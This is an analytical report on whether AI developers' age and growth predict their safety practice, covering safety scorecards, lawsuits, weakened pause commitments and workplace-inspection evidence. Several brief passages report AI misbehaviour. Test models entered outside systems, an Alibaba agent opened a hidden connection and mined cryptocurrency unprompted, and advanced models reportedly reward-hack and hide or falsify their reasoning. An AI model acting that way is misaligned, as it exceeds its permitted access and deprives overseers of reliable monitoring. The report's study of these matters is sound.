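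Rapid growth doesn't explain the ranking either. Anthropic has grown extremely fast and still came first in five of the six areas. This weakens the idea that a fast-growing company can't keep its procedures up to date, at least for procedures that outsiders can see.

### Two larger studies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers 12 companies and assesses only what each promised in its published framework. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored every framework on 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if its commitment met the highest standard. Vague wording, such as "we may consider", scored lower than a firm promise.

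Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what companies did instead of what they planned. Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the US government, such as testing their models, protecting the weights from theft and reporting what the models can and can't do. The researchers split these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had kept them. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

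| Company | Founded | Safety framework | White House promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1911 | – | 53% |
| Microsoft | 1975 | 18% | 73% |
| Apple | 1976 | – | 13% |
| Adobe | 1982 | – | 37% |
| Nvidia | 1993 | 16% | 50% |
| Amazon | 1994 | 18% | 67% |
| Google | 1998 | 20% | 77% |
| Naver | 1999 | 10% | – |
| Salesforce | 1999 | – | 50% |
| Palantir | 2003 | – | 37% |
| Meta | 2004 | 21% | 67% |
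| OpenAI | 2015 | 33% | 83% |
| Scale AI | 2016 | – | 37% |
| G42 | 2018 | 24% | – |
| Cohere | 2019 | 8% | 43% |
| Stability AI | 2019 | – | 37% |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 34% | 80% |
| Magic | 2022 | 11% | – |
| Inflection | 2022 | – | 37% |
| xAI | 2023 | 16% | – |

A company's age and its score are almost unrelated in both studies. The rank correlation is 0.02 for the frameworks and 0.03 for the White House promises. Companies founded before 2010 average 17% on their frameworks, and younger ones average 21%. On the White House promises, the older companies average 52% and the younger ones 53%.

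All three scorecards rank Anthropic and OpenAI above Google and Meta, and xAI ranks below all four wherever it appears. The link with age appears in some scorecards but not others because each also rates different companies. The 2026 index adds two young companies with very low scores, while the framework study adds Naver, an old company. The scorecards' agreement on this ranking is weaker support than it seems, because the institute based its indicators for safety frameworks on SaferAI's.

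A company's place in the industry predicts its score much better than its age does. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for companies that build the most advanced models, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other companies. Microsoft and Apple were founded a year apart, but Microsoft, a Forum member, scored 73%, compared with 13% for Apple, which isn't a member. Some of the promises made little sense for companies that weren't building frontier models. Apple also signed about ten months after most of the others, which gave it less time to publish evidence.

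Promises to stop when a model is too dangerous also show no pattern by age. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which of the 12 frameworks contain conditions for halting a model's release or further development. Five of the six older companies and four of the six younger ones have conditions for halting release, and four in each group have conditions for halting development. Several companies have since weakened such promises.

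Equal scores on paper are only weak evidence that companies are equally careful. A new company can quickly copy another company's written commitments, but not its established routines. SaferAI's researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. SaferAI had itself helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write its framework, which came third. A company can also break its written commitments, as xAI did when it released its Grok 4 model without publishing the test results it had promised in its framework.

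### What the scorecards reward

All three scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. The five companies that answered its 2026 survey took the top five places. xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, didn't answer this one and fell three places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but their answers also gave reviewers favorable information that they couldn't have found elsewhere.

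Two indicators measure cooperation with the institute or agreement with its aims more than they measure safety. One is whether a company completed the survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. Both are in an area with ten indicators, so they probably made little difference to the overall ranking.

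Openness can also lower a company's grade. OpenAI was the only developer to disclose when outside testing of its models took place relative to internal use. It said outside testers finished only after staff had been using the models widely for some time, and the institute recommended that it test earlier. Other developers may do the same or worse without disclosing it.

This bias could hide an effect of age or create one. Anthropic and OpenAI publish a lot about safety, partly because they want staff, customers and governments to trust them, so their grades may be too high. DeepSeek and Mistral publish little, so their grades may be too low. The scores alone don't show which error is larger.

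The grades also depend on the reviewers' judgment. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. Z.ai beat Alibaba by 0.01 points, and one slightly harsher reviewer could have reversed their order. Swapping those two alone would raise the correlation with age from 0.56 to 0.61.

Graders can reach very different results for the same company. The institute put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, and another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI rated Meta slightly higher than DeepMind. It attributes this to its study's narrower focus, since Meta's framework made more explicit promises about modeling risks and monitoring released models, while DeepMind did better on research and other work outside its framework.

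According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. A worried panel might grade every company harshly, which wouldn't affect the comparison by age, but it might also favor companies whose leaders talk about catastrophe, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, over those whose leaders play it down, such as Mistral. The White House study, which university researchers carried out with fixed criteria, also put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, so the institute's views can't fully explain their high scores.

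Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights. Anyone can inspect such a model, and business customers can add the safety controls they need. But users can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it if it proves dangerous. DeepSeek, which came second to last, also publishes its weights. The low scores of these two young companies may therefore reflect their decision to publish weights, which an older company could also make.

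### Lawsuits against young and old developers

Court cases might seem a better test than grades because they concern actual harm. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) says prosecutors blamed a reckless pursuit of profit. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. OpenAI says it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack.

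Courts have not yet ruled on the states' allegations, but some of the underlying events are troubling. According to the Future of Life Institute, 12 OpenAI employees reportedly saw signs of imminent danger in one user's conversations and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police, and it later said the case had not met its threshold for doing so. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI failed to detect. Eight months after the ban, the user, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

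OpenAI then relaxed its criteria for alerting police and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. This fits the idea that young companies develop some procedures only after a disaster. But staff had noticed the danger, and the company already had a rule for alerting police. The rule's threshold was too high, which is a mistake an older company can also make.

Meta's record is worse in one respect, because a jury has ruled against it. In 2026, jurors in New Mexico found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. They ordered it to pay $375 million, the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta later agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Most of this concerns social media, but New Mexico also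 alleged in its filings that Mark Zuckerberg personally approved letting minors use romantic chatbots despite staff warnings. Meta says the state selected documents to give a misleading picture.

Google has faced similar claims. In 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI settled five suits brought by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for suicides and other harm to children. Google said Character.AI was a separate company that designed and managed its own models. Another family has sued Google over its own chatbot, Gemini, alleging that it drove a 36-year-old man to suicide. Google says Gemini told the man it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

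Among the youngest developers, xAI has the most serious record. In January 2026, users of its Grok chatbot created sexualized images of real people. Researchers estimated that Grok produced about three million such images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. xAI first blamed its users. Eleven days later, it said it had stopped Grok's account on the social network X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but journalists found that the separate Grok app still allowed it. Three teenagers filed a class action in March.

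xAI has also had trouble over pollution. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI for running gas turbines without air permits at its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary and therefore exempt, and they issued a permit for 15 of them the following month. Air pollution has little to do with how safe a model is. But building first and getting permission later is what the theory of regulatory entrepreneurship predicts, and it suggests how a company may treat other rules that slow it down.

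### Why case counts mislead

The most popular chatbot will attract the most lawsuits even if it is no more dangerous than the others. Suppose that each year one user in ten million suffers a harm that leads to a lawsuit. A chatbot with a billion users would face 100 suits, and an equally safe one with 50 million would face five. The number of suits also depends on who the users are. Anthropic sells largely to businesses, so it has fewer opportunities to harm teenagers than OpenAI does, however careful either company is.

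Attorneys general also choose whom to sue. Seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October have Republican attorneys general, while 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. The difference may reflect politics and timing more than the two companies' conduct. The states sued under consumer protection law, which covers misleading claims as well as harm, so a developer that advertises its product as safe is easier to sue than one that makes no safety claims. Foreign companies such as DeepSeek are harder for American states to pursue.

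Federal investigators have also concentrated on young companies, at least in public. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, links the inquiry to scrutiny of security incidents that had not previously been public. The FTC has not found in this inquiry that either company broke the law.

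A simple count of incidents by company is almost useless for measuring the effect of age, because AI incident databases cover some companies better than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says one widely used database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The database's editors depend largely on English-language media and prominent cases, so they will miss more failures at DeepSeek than at OpenAI.

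### Failures in testing and security

During tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, a young company, and from Meta and Google, which are older, all gained access to real outside systems that they should not have entered. Google has run some of the world's largest computer networks for decades, so it should have been much less likely to make this mistake if inexperience were the main cause. But nobody knows how many tests each company ran or how thoroughly it searched its records, so these incidents can't show whose testing was safest.

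A security failure at DeepSeek suggests how a company's youth might contribute to such failures. In January 2025, when DeepSeek was less than two years old, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password. It contained more than a million records, including users' conversations with the chatbot. DeepSeek had not published a security contact, a basic measure that costs almost nothing to set up, so the researchers sent messages to every address and profile they could guess. Someone locked the database within about half an hour.

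During training, an experimental AI agent at Alibaba began probing internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, all without being told to. The researchers training the agent didn't notice, but Alibaba's firewall detected the activity because the company's cloud business already monitored its network for suspicious traffic. Alibaba had no published AI safety framework, so its ordinary security system provided the monitoring that such a framework is supposed to ensure.

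Two cases can't establish a general difference, but they point to a gap in the scorecards, which hardly measure routine security work. The institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models' weights, because they rarely disclose it. In the White House study, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on that subject for lack of public evidence. Older companies may have their greatest advantage in this kind of work, while young companies can do well on the published policies and research that the scorecards measure best.

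## What happened to safety commitments as AI companies grew

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic are young, but Google and Meta are older, so youth can't be the only reason. The companies' actions have not simply followed their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but it spent much of that year holding back models and moving engineers to safety work.

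Anthropic's size, its competitors and the technology all changed between 2023 and 2026, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered to a change in its promises. Its founders and stated purpose stayed the same, so they can't explain the change.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years.

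Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to its 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups to integrate their work more closely. Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do".

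The promise was also vague. One of Fortune's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it would have later, so OpenAI could have kept its promise while the team's share fell. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled its supply every year. On the most generous reading, the team would get 20 units a year, which is 20% of the total in the first year but 2.5% in the fourth. If the 20 units were spread evenly over four years, the team's share would fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

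Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on the long-term safety of advanced AI at the company had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year, while the company was hiring quickly. In October, OpenAI closed another team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were ready for advanced AI. The fall in numbers shows how a company can lose specialists faster than it replaces them, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to cut safety work, since some of the researchers resigned because they had lost confidence in the company's leaders.

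### Shorter tests and a looser framework

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that the safety team had to fit its main tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into about a week, and that staff were invited to a launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting only days to examine new models. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

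That reply may be partly right, because a computer can run in an hour tests that once took a team weeks. A model that differs only slightly from its predecessor may also need less testing. But someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and people need time to find the others.

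OpenAI published its safety framework in December 2023, promising to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. A new version in April 2025 allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI also removed mass persuasion from the dangers the framework covered, saying it would handle the problem through its usage rules.

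The framework still leaves the final decision with the people who run the business. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews a model's risks.

OpenAI tightened some controls in 2026, after its models broke into outside systems during tests. Fortune (2026) reports that the company introduced monitoring tools that alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of worrying behavior by a model. If the staff can't resolve the alert in that time, the tools pause the model automatically. Unlike the promise of computing power, this procedure has a deadline, and the pause that follows a missed deadline needs no manager's approval.

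### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy repeatedly since 2023. The policy originally matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind.

| Date | Version | Main changes |
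|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Sets out safeguards for each level of capability, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Allows Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones, and allows more time between full rounds of tests |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Adds new capability thresholds, but drops a promise to design the next level's tests in advance |
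| May 2025 | 2.2 | Narrows the kinds of insider that security under ASL-3 must stop |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Drops the promise to pause, and adds regular risk reports and published safety goals |
| April 2026 | 3.1 and 3.2 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause, and gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the safeguards already in place, whatever competitors do. For more capable models, it requires a delay in only two situations. In one, Anthropic is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In the other, all its main competitors have strong safety measures, and Anthropic must delay until it matches them. Neither situation includes a close race against a careless competitor, which is the most dangerous case according to models of AI races.

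Anthropic's main reason for the change was the collective action problem. It argued that if it stopped development while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial would give better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time it ends.

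Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to build alone. The research organization RAND describes a level of security meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, and says it is "currently not possible" to achieve. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it argued that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

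In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. A promise like that can make a company less honest about its own models.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded that no AI developer's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund think the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote made an exception for careless competitors, but they also say that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding and never corrected them.

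Williams and Freund's larger worry is that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model that it considers too dangerous. If Anthropic had paused, governments would have known that the company thought the danger was serious. If it instead released the model with a report admitting that the risk is high, the warning would attract much less attention. Still, Williams and Freund came to see the new policy more favorably, because an honest description of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They suggested that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, which it could meet whatever its competitors did, but Version 3.0 contains no such minimum.

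The timing of some changes gives critics a stronger argument than the wording does. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and put that standard into effect for the first time eight days later. It gave the reasonable explanation that the threats came mainly from users tricking a model, not from employees stealing it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do all the work of a junior AI researcher. That capability was a threshold that, if crossed, would have required the company to argue formally that it had dealt with the resulting risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement.

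Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, although it judged the model to be still below the threshold. It had also applied stricter safeguards in May 2025 without being certain that they were required. The company seems to have been cautious with its existing models while giving itself more discretion over future ones.

Some critics date Anthropic's first retreat much earlier. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and employees the impression that the company would never release the most capable model on the market. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as more capable than its competitors' models. An impression is much harder to enforce than a written policy, and the people involved may remember it differently.

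### What Anthropic did without the promise

Anthropic first had its Mythos models in February 2026, the month it dropped the promise to pause, but didn't make them generally available until June. Constantin (2026) reports in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* that only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use the models until Anthropic had built stronger safeguards against hacking. Dario Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

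This was one of nine costly decisions that Amodei listed in October in reply to a critic. Another was to keep biological safeguards so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Amodei chose the examples, and outsiders can't check how large the lead was, but they could see that ordinary customers had to wait four months for the model.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company would use the time to protect the model's weights and make its behavior more reliable, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused the general release of some new models because its tools for detecting misuse weren't good enough. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for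 latest frontier model to address security*, adds that Anthropic restricted its employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

Anthropic has also met some of the goals that replaced its older commitments. One was to build an internal system by January 2027 that could find ways around its biological safeguards at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this system in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic also met an easier goal, which only required it to start some ambitious security projects. The company sets these goals itself and grades its own progress.

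A voluntary delay protects people as well as a promised one while it lasts, but a promise matters when a company would rather not delay, because breaking it would damage the company's reputation. Anthropic had more than $100 billion in hand when it made its 2026 delays, so they don't show what it would do if it were short of money. The Next Web also points out that, four days before filing to go public, Anthropic released a version of the model it had withheld. This timing doesn't prove that the release was scheduled around the listing, since the safeguards may have been ready by then.

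### Google DeepMind and Meta moved the same way

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some had made their promises depend on what competitors did. The reviewers said this "moving goalpost" had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. They also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of its top executives.

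Meta's promise had a loophole from the start. In February 2025 it said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it couldn't reduce the risk. If a competitor's model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta could argue that its own model didn't "uniquely enable" it and that the rule didn't apply. Anthropic reached a similar position only after two and a half years of revisions.

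Google was also late to keep a simple promise. It had told governments that it would publish safety information about its major models, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without any. Google called the release experimental and published a short document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking its commitment. Google was 26 years old and had far more experience releasing software than OpenAI, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the delay.

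Older companies' promises about military work didn't last either. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI. Meta had banned military use of its models, but opened them to American defense agencies in November 2024. These cases weaken the idea that a company's promises become firmer as it ages, though military work isn't necessarily careless, and the younger companies changed their rules too.

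The three youngest developers have less history to examine. DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety frameworks when the institute assessed them, so neither had a promise to pause that it could weaken.

### Staff, money and computing power

Anthropic has said more about its safety staff than most developers, but mainly about transfers. Fortune reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic later moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If these groups don't overlap, they total roughly 300 people, or about 6% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at the end of September.

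Those numbers show growth in absolute terms, but the share of staff working on safety and security is harder to work out because the company was growing so fast. Fortune put its staff at 2,500 in June, less than half of September's 5,300, though the June number may have been out of date. If 10% of those 2,500 people worked on safety and security, transferring 300 more would increase the group from 250 to 550, but its share of 5,300 employees would still be about 10%. If the group had started at 20%, the same transfers would increase it from 500 to 800 while its share fell to about 15%. These examples leave out anyone Anthropic hired directly for safety work.

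Whether a company's total safety resources or their share of its overall resources matters more depends on the task. Testing a model takes roughly the same amount of work however many customers use it, but watching for misuse takes more work as customers multiply, as does checking what AI agents do inside the company as they do more. A company whose safety staff doubles while its customers and agents increase tenfold may be less safe than before, unless it automates much of the monitoring.

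There is even less evidence on computing power. Anthropic's estimate of 6% covers only one week, so it can't show a rise or a fall, and it isn't comparable with OpenAI's promise of 20%, which was a share of a different total. Counts of published safety papers may fall simply because a company has become more secretive.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published its safety staff and budget for each year since 2023, and Google and Meta report AI spending within much larger totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the share of staff and money going to safety has shrunk as these companies grew. The clearest evidence that it did comes from OpenAI in 2024, when one group of safety specialists shrank while the company expanded, but this relies on a former employee's count.

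### Doubts inside the companies

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described growing alarm about the companies' strongest unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and that the models had been hard to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

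Their concern had technical grounds. The companies train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a more capable model can find unintended ways to earn the reward, including getting around safety rules. Researchers used to rely on a model's written reasoning to catch this, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

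Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". It also said that keeping a dangerous model for internal use doesn't make it safe, because the company's own work gives the model plenty of opportunities to cause harm.

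The two dozen sources are a tiny fraction of the two companies' employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Their accounts are good evidence that a serious disagreement exists, but they don't reliably show how many employees hold each view. They also show that people inside these companies still look for danger and argue about it, whereas supervisors at Uber's driverless-car unit rarely watched the videos that would have revealed the problem.

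Anthropic's stock market listing revealed a different problem. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that it had at times struggled to preserve its concern for safety as it grew. Most of its early employees came from groups that worried about AI, but a company hiring thousands of people in a few years can't recruit them all from such groups. Amodei said in February 2026 that he spent a third or more of his time on the company's culture, which suggests he also thought it needed protecting.

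On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. One speaker was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety. The State of AI reports that Coxon had joined only that year, attracted by Anthropic's reputation, and found the safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. By his account, competition was more to blame than growth or bad faith. The Stanford studies of start-ups found that senior employees were the most likely to leave when a company changed its founders' approach. The departures of Sutskever and Leike from OpenAI fit that pattern better than Coxon's does.

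An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its original vision. But its prospectus is in tension with the essays of its chief executive, Amodei. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company will lose to its competitors if it fails. A month later, Amodei asked lawmakers to limit that process, proposing that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

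The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the training delay. This is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because it covers only one morning's trading and rumors about a breakthrough in code-breaking were also circulating. Still, it doesn't support the fear that shareholders would immediately object to a delay. They may be less patient if the company loses customers as a result.

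### Growth, competition or bad design

OpenAI's failure to give its safety team the computing power it had promised looks mostly like a result of growth. Demand for ChatGPT was growing faster than OpenAI could add chips, and chips used by the safety team couldn't serve customers. Competition is a weaker explanation because OpenAI had a clear lead for about a year after it released GPT-4. In race models, a leader uses some of its lead for safety, but OpenAI seems to have withheld computing power from the safety team while it was ahead. Vague wording made the promise easier to break, but OpenAI could have fixed that by naming a clear figure.

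The promises to pause follow a different pattern. Four companies, aged from about 5 to 28 years, weakened them within roughly two years, although Google and Meta were growing much more slowly than Anthropic. Competition could explain this. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote exceptions that refer explicitly to competitors, and Anthropic held Mythos back when it believed it was several months ahead. A company also loses less ground by waiting when its competitor waits too. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a step similar to Anthropic's training delay only a few hours after Anthropic did.

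There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. Blaming competitors is flattering to a company because it implies that the company would have behaved well without them. Anthropic admitted in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because it expected pressure from competitors, before that pressure had forced it to choose. Companies that copy one another's frameworks may also weaken them in the same way without facing any particular pressure.

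Bad design was also a real reason to rewrite the commitments. Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had crossed some of its thresholds, and no company should promise a level of security that nobody can achieve. Some revisions were clear improvements, such as the risk reports that now cover certain models before their release. But bad design doesn't explain why the new commitments required less. If companies had only been correcting mistakes, they should have tightened their rules for stopping about as often as they loosened them. Anthropic's major changes to its stopping rules all gave it more freedom to continue, and it made one just as it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

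The argument that young companies underinvest in safety also implies that their safety practice should improve as they develop routines, and some of it did. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had automatic monitoring that neither had in 2023, and Anthropic had moved hundreds of people to safety and security work. Over the same period, written promises to stop became weaker at both old and young companies. Experience seems to help companies build tools and procedures, but it hasn't made them more willing to bind themselves to stop.

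Anthropic's next decision will help distinguish between these explanations. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI can't be built safely, and he has said it may extend the training delay if its safeguards aren't good enough by January 2027. If Anthropic keeps waiting after OpenAI resumes training, competition will look like a weaker influence than the history of these promises suggests. If Anthropic resumes as soon as OpenAI does, before its safeguards are finished, competition will be the most likely reason.

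## Which arrangements keep safety practice in place

Random government inspections have the best evidence behind them. Randomly inspected workplaces tend to have slightly fewer injuries afterwards and seem no more likely to close. But neither American nor European law provides for regular government inspections of AI developers. The developers rely mostly on outside evaluators they choose and on internal reviewers whom executives can overrule.

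A safety process is durable if it still operates after a change of leadership, a funding shock or a rival's release. The table ranks nine arrangements that might make safety practice durable, starting with those that have the best evidence.

| Arrangement | Strength of evidence | Evidence from other industries | Position in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inspection | Predicts safer outcomes | Two studies of American workplaces | No regular inspections |
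| Outside attention | Predicts safer outcomes | Studies of mines and of listed companies | Greatest at listed companies |
| Spare money | Predicts safer outcomes | Airlines' profits and accidents | Varies widely |
| Outside evaluators | Plausible | A trial with auditors whom factories couldn't choose | Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own |
| Reporting channels | Plausible | Fewer lawsuits where staff report more | Weak or missing at several developers |
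| Power to stop a release | Plausible | Investigations of disasters | Executives can often overrule it |
| AI safety laws | Plausible | Depends on what they require | In force in California and the EU |
| Compulsory insurance | Only on paper | Some evidence from workplace insurance | Neither California nor the EU requires it |
| White House accord | Only on paper | None | First deadline is 31 December 2026 |

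### Inspection

Inspectors usually visit places they already suspect, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can make inspections look useless or even harmful. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, avoids this problem by choosing some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones.

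In its review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the US Department of Labor reports that injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims by 26%. Inspected firms did as well as the others on sales, employment, credit ratings and survival.

In the Oregon study, safer workplaces were less likely to survive. If safety measures had put those firms out of business, inspections that improved safety should also have closed some firms. Levine and colleagues found no sign of this, though their study of 818 firms could have missed a small effect.

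The Labor Department rated the study's evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't know the full list from which OSHA had drawn its random sample, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other features. Levine (2012) nevertheless told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

The same team's later trial suggests a smaller benefit. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded it, 13,251 workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average entered an OSHA inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Those that OSHA picked had 3% fewer serious injuries over the next few years. OSHA inspected only about 80% of them, so the effect of an actual inspection was closer to 4%. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.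 The estimate may also be too low, because OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces it hadn't picked.

Even a small effect can be worth paying for. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries on average, or one for every $4,250. This excludes what employers spent fixing the problems.

Neither study compared young firms with old ones. Lynda Robson's survey of young businesses in Ontario is more relevant, and found that a recent inspection predicted more safety activity. Inspectors may have prompted that activity, or they may have visited firms whose obvious hazards were already forcing the owners to act. Trucking regulators also audit new companies, but only after their trucks are on the road.

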